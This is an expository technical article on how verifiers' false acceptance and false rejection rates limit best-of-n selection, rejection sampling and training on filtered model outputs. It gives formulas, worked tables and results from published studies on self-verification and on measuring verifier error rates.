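# How verifier error rates limit best-of-n selection and training on filtered samples

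## What filtering a model's answers involves

Filtering a language model's output means drawing many answers to the same question, checking each one automatically, and keeping only those that pass. This can work because the model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers differ, and some may be right where others are wrong. One of the surviving answers can go to the user as the final answer, or all of them can go back into training so that the model produces similar answers more often. The checker is called a *verifier*, and it can be a line of code that compares two numbers or a second language model that reads the whole answer.

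Verifiers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, and these error rates limit how much filtering can help. With a few formulas, we can use the rates to help decide whether to filter, how many answers to draw per question, and whether to train on the accepted answers, either once or over several rounds. The formulas are wrong mainly when the model can learn to reproduce the particular mistakes that its verifier accepts.

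### One coding question and its tests

HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, each with its own unit tests. A unit test pairs an input with the output a correct program must return. Problem 58 asks for a Python function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], the function must return [2, 3].

To filter answers to this problem, we might have the model write the function 50 times. A small program runs each version on the test inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. It keeps the versions that match on every test and discards the rest. We then either pick one of the remaining versions to submit or use them all as training examples.

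The filter can accept wrong code. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) includes a version of this function that ChatGPT wrote. It finds the shared elements and sorts them, but its last line converts the sorted list to a set, a Python structure that does not preserve order. The function passes the problem's own tests because the numbers happen to come out sorted on those inputs. When both input lists are [6, 8, 1], a case that Liu and colleagues added, the numbers come out in the wrong order.

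### What a verifier compares an answer with

The simplest verifiers compare the end of an answer with a stored reference answer. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trains a model on counting problems with whole-number solutions, and the verifier checks whether the last integer on the model's answer line exactly matches the reference. Most subjects need a looser comparison, since an exact text match would reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) puts mathematical answers into a standard form before comparing them, and accepts approximate matches of wording on science questions. A rule-based verifier can also work without a reference answer by checking whether the response follows the prompt's instructions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes prompts with constraints such as a word limit or a required keyword. A short piece of code checks each type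 of constraint, and a response stays in the data only if it satisfies every constraint in its prompt.

Unit tests check whether a program behaves as expected on inputs that somebody chose. For work on real software, *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) builds such tests from changes that programmers have already merged into public code repositories. Each set of tests must fail on the code before the fix and pass on the code after it. This shows that the tests can distinguish one wrong program from one right one, but not whether they will correctly pass or fail the thousands of other programs a model might write.

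Proof checkers check each step of a formal proof against the rules of a logical system. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, class them as oracles, meaning that a proof which passes is certain to be valid. However, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of verifier errors, that the checker certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be a faithful translation of the original problem.

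A reward model is a neural network trained to score answers. It usually has no reference answer to compare against, so it relies on what it learned from its training examples. The verifiers in Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, are reward models that read a problem and a proposed solution and output the probability that the solution is correct.

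Finally, a general language model can act as judge, following written instructions. Some judges get a reference answer. In *OneSearch-VL* (2026), GPT-4o compares a research agent's final response with the reference, allowing for different phrasings of the same answer. A second check, of the process, then rejects runs that never used a tool effectively or that contradicted what the tools returned. Other judges get a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses rubrics only for tasks that are hard to check with rules and test cases, and on those tasks the model being trained judges its own answers.

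According to Gupta and Joshi, answer-matching rules err mostly by rejecting right answers, while language-model judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones, though both tendencies have exceptions.

### Correct answers and accepted answers

An answer is *correct* if it does what the person who set the question wanted, and *accepted* if the verifier passes it. Studying verifier errors requires keeping these two properties separate, which takes some care because people usually observe only whether an answer was accepted.

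What counts as correct is also partly a choice, which has to be made before measuring any error rate. An answer that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning is correct if only the number matters, but wrong if the reasoning matters too, as it might when the answer will be used to train a model to reason. In that case, a verifier that checks only the number makes an error by accepting the answer.

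Suppose a model answers one question 1,000 times and is right 20% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The *base rate*, p, is the probability that an unfiltered answer is correct, here 200 out of 1,000, or 0.2. The *true positive rate*, T, is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer, 180 out of 200, or 0.9. The remaining 0.1 is the false negative rate. The *false positive rate*, F, is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, 80 out of 800, or 0.1.

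*Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Here it is 180 out of 260, about 69%, and in general

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

So filtering has raised the share of correct answers from 20% to 69%. But 31% of the accepted answers are wrong, even though the false positive rate is only 10%. Both figures count the same 80 answers, but F divides them by the 800 wrong answers and the 31% divides them by the 260 accepted ones. The two are easy to confuse, and doing so makes the verifier in this example look about three times better than it is. Precision depends on the model as well as the verifier, since p appears in the formula, so a precision measured with one model can't be carried over to a weaker one.

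Terminology varies across the literature. Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" to describe the model that writes the code, whereas F describes the tests that check it. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use "precision" for how often one can pick out the correct samples from a collection. Gupta and Joshi write ρ⁺ for F and ρ⁻ for 1 − T.

*Youden's index*, J, is T − F, or 0.8 in the table. Accepting answers by coin toss would let through half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so J would be zero. J is negative for a verifier that accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones. Filtering raises the share of correct answers exactly when J is positive.

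*Coverage*, which many papers call pass@n or pass@k, is the probability that at least one of n answers is correct. It doesn't depend on a verifier. For a single question with independent attempts, each correct with probability p, coverage equals 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.2, it is 67% for five attempts, 89% for ten and 99% for twenty. Coverage is the highest accuracy that any method of choosing among the n answers can reach, because a method can't choose a correct answer if there isn't one.

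The formula applies to each question separately, and it gives badly wrong results when used with an average base rate. Brown and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempt SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues that come with tests. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If every issue had a base rate of 0.159, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. The base rates must therefore differ widely between issues, with many at or near zero.

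The table's arithmetic is safest when each mistake is a *random error*, one that the verifier makes independently on each check, with a probability that depends only on whether the answer is correct. The tests for problem 58 make a *systematic error*, one that depends on a property of the code, so they pass the faulty function every time the model writes it. A kind of wrong answer that a verifier always or nearly always accepts is a *blind spot*. A verifier can have an F of 0.1 averaged over a thousand questions and still have an F of 1 for the wrong answer a model most often gives to one of them.

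### Submitting, training once, training repeatedly

There are two ways to choose an answer to submit. In accept/reject selection, we draw answers until the verifier accepts one, then submit that answer. This is called *rejection sampling*, as is keeping every accepted answer from a fixed batch. With the numbers in the table, the verifier accepts 26% of draws, so getting an accepted answer takes about four draws on average. The verifier evaluates each answer separately, and all accepted answers count as equally good.

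Highest-score selection, or *best-of-n*, draws n answers and submits the one with the top score, so it needs a verifier that gives graded scores. *V-STaR* (2024) calls this best-of-k. Best-of-n always submits an answer, even when all n are wrong, whereas accept/reject selection can use up its budget and return nothing. In an early use in 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI drew 100 solutions to each grade-school word problem and submitted the one their trained verifier ranked first. This raised accuracy about as much as using a model thirty times larger would have.

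Accepted answers can also be used as training data. *Filtered self-training* means fine-tuning a model (continuing its training on a small, chosen set of examples) on its own answers that the verifier accepted. In Chaudhry's small experiment with one round of this, the base model answered 100 problems of mixed difficulty 192 times each, for a total of 19,200 answers. After Chaudhry removed the rejected answers and exact duplicates, 7,961 remained to train on. Only 595 of those came from the 34 hard problems, because the model seldom solved them. The filter thus changes the mix of questions in the training data as well as the share of correct answers.

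In practice, the accepted answers often come from a stronger model than the one being trained. In *Marathoner* (2026), the model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 computer tasks under each of three agent programs. About a quarter of the attempts, between 13,000 and 14,200 per program, passed all their unit tests and were used to fine-tune a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. The two-by-two table still applies, but p now describes the stronger model.

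One can also repeat the round, using the newly trained model to produce the next batch of answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this early on with written-out reasoning in *STaR*. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, generated a new set with the fine-tuned model, and repeated the process until performance levelled off. Questions the model never solved would have added no training data, so for those they gave the model the answer as a hint and had it reason towards that answer.

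Reinforcement learning from verifier rewards uses the same checks but also trains on rejected answers. The version in Chaudhry's comparison, called GRPO, draws eight answers to a problem, gives each a reward of 1 or 0 according to the verifier, and adjusts the model to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. It repeats this 300 times, drawing new answers from the adjusted model each time. If all eight answers get the same reward, the problem has no effect on that step. When the verifier rejects a correct answer, filtered self-training only loses an example, whereas reinforcement learning can make the model less likely to give that answer.

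All of this is now ordinary practice in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable product. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls fine-tuning on accepted runs a standard method for training agents. *GLM-5* (2026) describes using rejection sampling to prepare the model's training examples of logical reasoning, coding and agent work, before a stage of reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi write that such rewards now underpin most open reasoning models.

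## Checking that the verifier raises the share of correct answers

Filtering can fail to raise the share of correct answers, or even lower it. For a single question, it raises the share exactly when the verifier accepts correct answers at a higher rate (T) than wrong ones (F). A verifier can meet this condition and still accept mostly wrong answers. Rates pooled over many questions can also mislead, because the pooled T can exceed the pooled F even if filtering doesn't change the share of correct answers on any one question.

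### The condition for one question

Take a question whose base rate p is neither 0 nor 1. The verifier accepts a fraction A = pT + (1 − p)F of the answers, so by Bayes' rule the precision is pT/A. Subtracting the base rate gives

precision − p = p(T − A)/A = p(1 − p)(T − F)/A,

where the second step uses T − A = (1 − p)(T − F). As long as the verifier accepts something, p, 1 − p and A are all positive, so the sign of the change is the sign of T − F. For the 1,000 answers in the earlier example, the change is 0.128/0.26, or 49 percentage points.

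Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive the same formula for precision for rejection sampling on a single question. They note that accuracy stays at the base rate when the verifier's verdict is independent of correctness (T = F).

The verifier's overall accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, is no substitute for comparing T with F. If only 2% of answers are correct, a verifier that rejects 99% of answers at random gives the right verdict 97% of the time. But its T and F are both 0.01, so filtering achieves nothing. Conversely, a verifier with T = 0.3 and F = 0.2 rejects most correct answers and still raises a base rate of 20% to 27%. (Improving a model by training it on the accepted answers requires more than T > F.)

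### The odds form

The odds that an answer is correct are the probability that it is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong. Among accepted answers, the ratio of correct to wrong is pT to (1 − p)F, so

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × T/F.

With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by nine. If the base rate is 0.2, the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, so 69% of accepted answers are correct. On a harder question with a base rate of 0.02, the odds rise from 1:49 to 9:49, which is 15.5%, so about 85% of accepted answers are still wrong. Each further round of training would multiply the odds by T/F again if the model reproduced its accepted answers exactly and the error rates stayed fixed.

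Youden's index J shows whether the verifier raises or lowers the share of correct answers, but not by how much. A verifier with T = 0.8 and F = 0 has the same J as one with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, but every answer the first one accepts is correct.

### How low the false positive rate must be

Setting the precision equal to a target q and solving for F gives the largest false positive rate that reaches the target:

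F = T·p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q).

The table applies this to a target of 90% precision, with T = 0.9 throughout.

| Base rate | Precision if F = 0.1 | Largest F for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 69% | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.011 |
| 0.02 | 15.5% | 0.002 |
| 0.002 | 1.8% | 0.0002 |

The limit falls so fast because wrong answers far outnumber correct ones when the base rate is low. At a base rate of 0.02, 1,000 answers include 20 correct ones, and the verifier accepts 18 of them. If 90% of the accepted answers are to be correct, it can accept only two of the 980 wrong ones. A verifier that accepts few wrong answers on a balanced test set can therefore still accept far too many on questions the model rarely gets right.

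False negatives do much less damage here. For the same question with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, eliminating every false negative would raise precision from 15.5% to 16.9%, whereas eliminating every false positive would raise it to 100%. Both changes are 10 percentage points, but precision depends on the ratio T/F, which changes more when F moves by that amount because F is smaller.

False negatives mostly increase the number of samples needed. Dorner and colleagues give the average number of draws per accepted answer as 1/(pT + (1 − p)F). If F is zero and p is 0.02, this is 56 draws at T = 0.9 and 111 at T = 0.45, and the accepted answer is correct in both cases. If F is above zero, halving T also halves the odds that an accepted answer is correct, so a verifier that misses many correct answers needs a lower F to reach the same odds.

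Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, fine-tuned a model on its own programs, keeping the number of examples per problem fixed. Hiding three quarters of each problem's correct programs, as false negatives would, changed accuracy on new problems by −0.03 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a quarter of the examples with wrong programs lowered accuracy by 1.58 points. They had drawn 48 programs per problem, so enough correct ones remained when most were hidden. False negatives would have lowered accuracy more if they had left some problems with no examples.

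Such losses are most likely on hard questions. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. T rose steadily as the questions got easier, while the rate at which the models caught wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Correct answers are already rare on hard questions, and the verifier also rejects a larger share of them.

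Wrong answers from stronger models were also harder to detect, so F rises with the ability of the model being checked. This means we cannot measure a verifier's T/F on one model and apply it to another. Filtering can therefore help a weaker model more. When GPT-4o did the checking, the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank by about three quarters.

### Why pooled error rates can mislead

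The proof above covers a single question, so filtering helps on a question only if T exceeds F there. Suppose the model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. The verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, which is 90% on the easy question and 10% on the hard one. With 100 answers to each question, the results are as follows.

| | Easy question | Hard question | Pooled |
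|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct and accepted | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Wrong and accepted | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Base rate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| T | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| F | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| J | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Precision | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |

If we submit one accepted answer to each question, we'll be right 90% of the time on the easy one and 10% on the hard one, the same as without the verifier. Precision in the pooled column is 82%, against a base rate of 50%, only because 90 of the 100 accepted answers belong to the easy question. As training data, the accepted answers are 82% correct, but most of them answer a question that the model could already handle.

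Pooling can also make a verifier that works look as if it doesn't. If T is 0.2 and F is 0.1 on the easy question, and T is 0.9 and F is 0.8 on the hard one, filtering raises accuracy on both, yet the pooled J is −0.46.

The remedy is to compute the change in accuracy on each question and average the changes. *Variation in Verification* does this, using the unfiltered answers when the verifier rejects every answer to a question. A positive average doesn't guarantee that T exceeds F on every question, because a verifier can lower accuracy on some questions and still raise the average.

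The problem is common when the verifier is a model's confidence in its own answers. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, studied scores based on how strongly a model favours particular next words as it writes. They tested five models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, computing the score in four ways. In all 20 combinations of model and scoring method, the score predicted which questions the model tended to get right better than it distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the score was close to chance at picking out the right answers to a given question. Such a score can still help decide how many answers to draw for each question.

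Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, found that better-calibrated confidence scores can be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, answers given 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. The researchers used confidence to weight a vote among several answers to the same question. With the best-calibrated method, in which the model rated each answer 0 or 1, the vote needed 10% fewer answers than an ordinary majority vote. Given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, this method favoured the right one only 52% of the time. Using the probability that the model assigned to a rating of 1 gave worse calibration, but it favoured the right answer 62% of the time and reduced the number of answers needed by 46%.

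### Models that check their own answers

T > F is especially uncertain when the same model writes and checks the answers, since whatever led it to a wrong answer may also lead it to accept that answer. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this self-checking helps. Its *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of the answers after filtering minus their accuracy before. The paper filters the answers to each question separately and then averages over questions, so a verifier that only recognises easy questions has a gap of zero.

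The researchers drew 128 answers to each question and had the model check each answer once. The main experiments used base models, which have only been trained to predict text, because further training could confuse the comparison. In the multiple-choice form of the check, an answer's score was the probability that the model would call it "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". One version of the filter kept the top fifth of the answers to each question. In another form of the check, the model wrote a short justification before giving its verdict, either as a yes or no or as a mark out of ten. The researchers also ran tournaments in which the model compared answers in pairs.

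The table shows some of their results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap, multiple choice (top fifth) | Gap, yes or no with justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3 | −1.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2 | +7.4 | +4.1 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9 | −5.6 | +1.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4 | +4.9 | +4.0 |
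| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7 | +2.4 | +2.5 |

The form of the check could determine whether filtering raised or lowered accuracy. Qwen-1.5 14B lost 5.6 points when it filtered its answers with a multiple-choice check, but gained 1.8 points when it wrote a justification before each yes-or-no verdict. Across all 21 models, the yes-or-no check with a justification never lowered accuracy by more than 0.02 points, though its largest gain was only 4.1 points.

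Song and colleagues concluded that small models can't improve themselves this way, but their full results are mixed. Qwen-1.5 0.5B fits the claim, since its gaps were at or below zero for most checks. Llama-2 7B, which they also name as an example, had small positive gaps for nearly all checks. Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.4 points when it kept the top fifth of its answers, but lost 6.6 points when it used a fixed cut-off on the same kind of score.

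Larger models did better on a second measure, the *relative gap*, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. With the yes-or-no check, the relative gap rose from 0.4% for the smallest Qwen-2 model to 20% for the largest. For some kinds of check, it grew roughly in line with the logarithm of pre-training compute. The ordinary gap showed no such trend, and neither did the relative gap in two of the three chat-tuned model families tested. When a different model did the checking, a larger verifier increased the gap and a stronger answering model reduced it.

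Combining checks helped a little. For Qwen-2 72B, requiring an answer to pass three checks gave a gap of 3.7 points, against 2.5 for the best single check. Any benefit depends on how much the checks' mistakes overlap. If two checks made independent errors, requiring an answer to pass both would multiply their T/F ratios, so two ratios of 9 would give a combined ratio of 81.

Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering changed that by less than 0.3 points. Song and colleagues suggest that recognising the right answer to a factual question takes the same knowledge as producing it.

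A check that is simple in principle only helps if the model can carry it out. A filled sudoku grid is much easier to check than to complete, yet only a few of the largest models gained much from filtering on four-by-four puzzles. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's share of correct answers from 9% to 26%, while Llama-2 70B started at 0.9% and had essentially no correct answers left afterward.

In another experiment, Qwen-1.5 models trained for several rounds on their own answers, which they checked and filtered themselves in each round. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models from 7B to 72B. Accuracy on a single attempt improved, but coverage over many attempts declined. Coverage did not decline when the true answers were used for filtering, but it did when the 72B model checked the 7B model's answers, because on some questions the smaller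 model converged on wrong answers that the larger one accepted.

After the first round, the 7B and 14B models improved more than the gap predicted because training also taught them to write their answers in the required format. Someone who measured accuracy only after training would have wrongly credited the extra gain to the verifier choosing better answers.

### What later work adds

Those results come from models released by 2024. Researchers have since tested newer models and a wider range of verifiers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. They define *verifier gain* as the verifier's precision minus the accuracy of the model answering the questions. To test whether it predicts real improvement, they ran rejection sampling with all 144 pairings of 12 models, allowing up to ten attempts per question. Verifier gain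 correlated with the actual improvement, and more strongly at ten attempts than at three, as expected, since the formula assumes unlimited draws. Estimating it takes little compute because each answer needs only one check.

However, Lu and colleagues compute precision over a whole benchmark, so verifier gain can come from a larger share of easy questions among the accepted answers. For the easy and hard questions in the table above, verifier gain would be 32 points, but rejection sampling would not raise accuracy at all. Their experiment supports using verifier gain to rank pairs of models, but verifier gain is less reliable for predicting how much accuracy will rise.

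Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a verifier in a different model family. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions more closely resembled those they were checking. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek reasoning models gained almost nothing from self-checking, which seems to conflict with the trend Song and colleagues found. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while answering, so a second check finds few remaining errors. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This is indirect evidence, since a model can write such a phrase without checking anything.

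The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) notes that strong reasoning models often struggle to assess their own solutions without a reference answer. It describes adding self-verification to the model's training to address this.

Lu and colleagues agree with Song and colleagues that checking helps more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) show in *The Future of Facts* that the result for facts depends on what the model was trained on. They trained eight models on invented facts and found that the models could recognise a true statement before they could produce the fact. This gap usually closed as training continued, but training on unrelated facts could reopen it. After the researchers changed a fact, models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. These tests mostly used statements that the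 researchers supplied, so they don't directly measure the gain from filtering a model's own answers, which is zero if the model never produces the right one.

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, compared training on a model's own verdicts with training on true labels, using logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Their method trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. One round of self-checked training raised Gemma 3 1B's accuracy only from 7.8% to 8.4%. Gemma 3 4B rose from 31.0% to 40.7% after one round and 44.1% after three, still below the 46.6% it reached after one round with true labels. Adding a round on true labels after the self-checked training raised it to about 53%, so the model could still improve with more accurate verdicts.

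## Measuring the verifier's error rates

The formulas so far take T and F as known. Using them requires estimating both rates from labelled answers, and the estimates hold only for the model that wrote those answers and for similar questions. Published rates can help in choosing a verifier to try, but they can't replace this measurement.

### The procedure

1. Draw several answers to each question from the model whose output the verifier will filter, using the same prompt and sampling settings as the real run.
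2. Run the verifier on every answer and store its verdicts.
3. Label the answers with a more trusted grader, such as a person or a much larger set of tests.
4. For each question, or each band of similarly difficult questions, compute T and F with confidence intervals.
5. Keep the trusted grader out of the filter, and don't use its labels to tune the filter and then again to report the filter's error rates.

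In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) uses a labelled pilot of this kind, typically with 8 to 64 answers per question, to plan how to allocate a sampling budget. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues drew 64 answers per question but had each verifier check only eight, four correct and four wrong where possible. Balancing the sample doesn't bias T or F on a question, because each rate uses only the correct or only the wrong answers. But the share of accepted answers that are correct in a balanced sample can't be used to estimate precision, which depends on the real base rate.

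For code, the trusted grader can be a larger test suite. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) checked the original tests of MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, against an extension called MBPP+, which has about 105 tests per task instead of about three. For mathematics, *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label 8,000 answers by comparing them with reference answers. Two people then labelled 200 of these, and their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.933 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

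If the grader were also part of the filter, it would have called every accepted answer correct, so the measured F would be zero whatever the true rate. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the wrong programs they found if the original tests had served as both verifier and benchmark.

Even a good grader's mistakes can distort the estimate of F, especially when F is small. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, the verifier has T = 0.9 and F = 0.002, and the grader marks 2% of correct answers as wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, the grader labels 510 as wrong, including 10 that are correct. The verifier accepts about one of the 500 wrong answers and nine of the 10 mislabelled ones, so F appears to be 10/510, or about 2%, which is ten times its true value. Checking by hand every answer that the verifier accepts and the grader rejects corrects this error, and there are usually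 few such answers. This check doesn't find wrong answers that both accept, so F will look too low if the grader misses the same errors as the verifier. This is a reason not to use a grader from the verifier's model family.

False negatives are among the answers that the verifier rejects and the grader accepts. In *TinyV* (2025), two language models re-examined answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. A manual review of 200 of the apparent false negatives tested the labels. The two models also found three questions with wrong reference answers, which better matching rules would not fix.

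### How many labels it takes

If a verifier accepts each wrong answer with probability F, it rejects all of m independent wrong answers with probability (1 − F)ᵐ. This probability equals 0.05 when F = 1 − 0.05^(1/m), which is close to 3/m for m above about 30 because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So if a verifier rejects all m wrong answers, its F is below about 3/m, with 95% confidence.

The table applies this to the earlier example of a 90% precision target with T = 0.9.

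| Base rate | Largest F for 90% precision | Wrong answers needed, none accepted | Total answers to draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 0.025 | 120 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 270 | 300 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 1,470 | 1,500 |
| 0.002 | 0.0002 | 14,970 | 15,000 |

Showing that F is below 0.002 thus takes about 1,500 wrong answers. In every row, the total includes about 30 correct answers, of which the verifier accepts 27. Even if we see no false acceptances, the expected number could still be as high as three. With three false acceptances, 27 of the 30 accepted answers would be correct, or 90%.

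These counts are minimums because they assume the verifier makes no mistakes during the test. One false acceptance raises the bound from 3/m to about 4.7/m, and two raise it to 6.3/m. A verifier with F = 0.001 meets the 0.002 limit but has only a 22% chance of rejecting all 1,500 wrong answers. The test should be two or three times larger unless the verifier's error rate is far below the limit.

A rough test of the verifier is not enough when the model is rarely right. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many questions, using a verifier to decide which ones still needed work. Its method still beat taking the questions in turn when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers, but the gain nearly vanished when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong ones. A test on 30 wrong answers can't reliably distinguish an F of 5% from an F of zero.

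At a base rate of 0.02, the verifier accepts only about 30 of the 1,500 answers, and any false acceptances must be among those. The trusted grader therefore only needs to grade the accepted answers and a random sample of the rejected ones, to confirm that nearly all the rejected answers are wrong. T is harder to estimate at this base rate. Even if every answer were labelled, the estimate would rest on only 30 correct answers, and if the verifier accepted 27 of them, the 95% interval would run from 0.73 to 0.98.

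The counts also assume that answers are independent, but answers to the same question are not, because systematic errors recur. Zhang estimated that 47.6% of 2,821 programs that had passed the original MBPP tests but failed the extended ones were truly wrong. The 95% interval was 36.4% to 60.5% after accounting for programs from the same task. Treating the programs as independent would have given an interval about four points wide instead of 24. By that measure, the 2,821 programs provided about as much information as 70 independent ones. Labeling a few answers to each of many questions is therefore better than labeling many answers to a few questions.

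A few answers, however, give very little information about any single question. Zhang notes that when a task had four passing programs and none was wrong, the true share of wrong programs among those that pass could still be as high as 60%. Grouping questions into difficulty bands is a workable compromise. Iyengar applies the same idea statistically, pulling each question's estimate towards the overall average when that question has little data.

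The difficulty bands matter because error rates vary so much between them. *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning* reports a false acceptance rate of 13.8% for a model checking its own work on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rate runs from 1.4% on the easiest of five levels to 30.8% on the hardest, so the average is far from the rate at either end. False negative rates vary too. Gupta and Joshi report that, in data from Zhou and colleagues, verifiers rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% in the easiest. One cause is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a mistake in their own solution can lead them to reject a correct answer. On hard problems, 39% of the false negatives contained such a mistake.

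### Error rates by kind of verifier

The table gives measured rates for several kinds of verifier, with the odds multiplier, T/F, in the last column. The rates for the answer-matching rule and the language-model verifier come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and those for the reward model come from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025). Iyengar measured the judges. Xu, He and colleagues measured the public tests, the few example tests that come with a programming problem, in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

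| Verifier | Answers checked | Correct answers rejected (1 − T) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | T/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching rule | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | no finite estimate |
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 2.5 |
| Judge picked at random from eight language models | MATH-500 | 6.9% | 50.7% | 1.8 |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | Set with artificially corrupted answers | 39.2% | 2.0% | 30 |
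| Public unit tests | CodeContests, programs by Qwen3-4B | 0% | 8.7% | 11 |

The judges accept 93% of correct answers, but they are the weakest filter here because they also accept half of the wrong ones. The reward model rejects two in five correct answers but does far more to raise the odds that an accepted answer is correct. Its F is probably too low, because the wrong answers were made by corrupting text, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot. The procedure therefore starts with samples from the model itself.

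Answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model, and over 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct. T, the share of correct answers accepted, averaged 0.86 and fell to 0.78 on one of the newer datasets. Gupta and Joshi report a T of only 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions. Rules usually reject correct answers because they differ from the reference in language, format or notation. T also varies with the checker's configuration. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Xin in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Xin also found a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, so F isn't always zero even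 for simple rules.

Precision depends on how often the model is right, so a precision of 99% doesn't prove that F is tiny. With a base rate of 80% and T = 0.86, a checker with 99% precision could have an F of 3.5%. The same checker would have a precision of only about 34% on questions with a base rate of 2%. An observed F of zero should be reported with the number of wrong answers tested, because accepting zero out of 100 shows only that F is below about 3%.

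Unit tests err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. Before any training, Zhang drew 16 programs per MBPP task from a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and found that 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. In the audit of 2,821 such programs mentioned above, which came from later training runs, fewer than half were actually wrong. The rest included correct programs that a faulty extended test rejected, programs tested on inputs that broke the task's own rules, and programs that timed out. The share judged wrong was 69% under the first version of the audit rules and fell as Zhang identified more of these cases. With two other small models, it was 45% and 63%. If about half of the original 15.3% were also wrong, roughly 7% of the accepted programs would be wrong.

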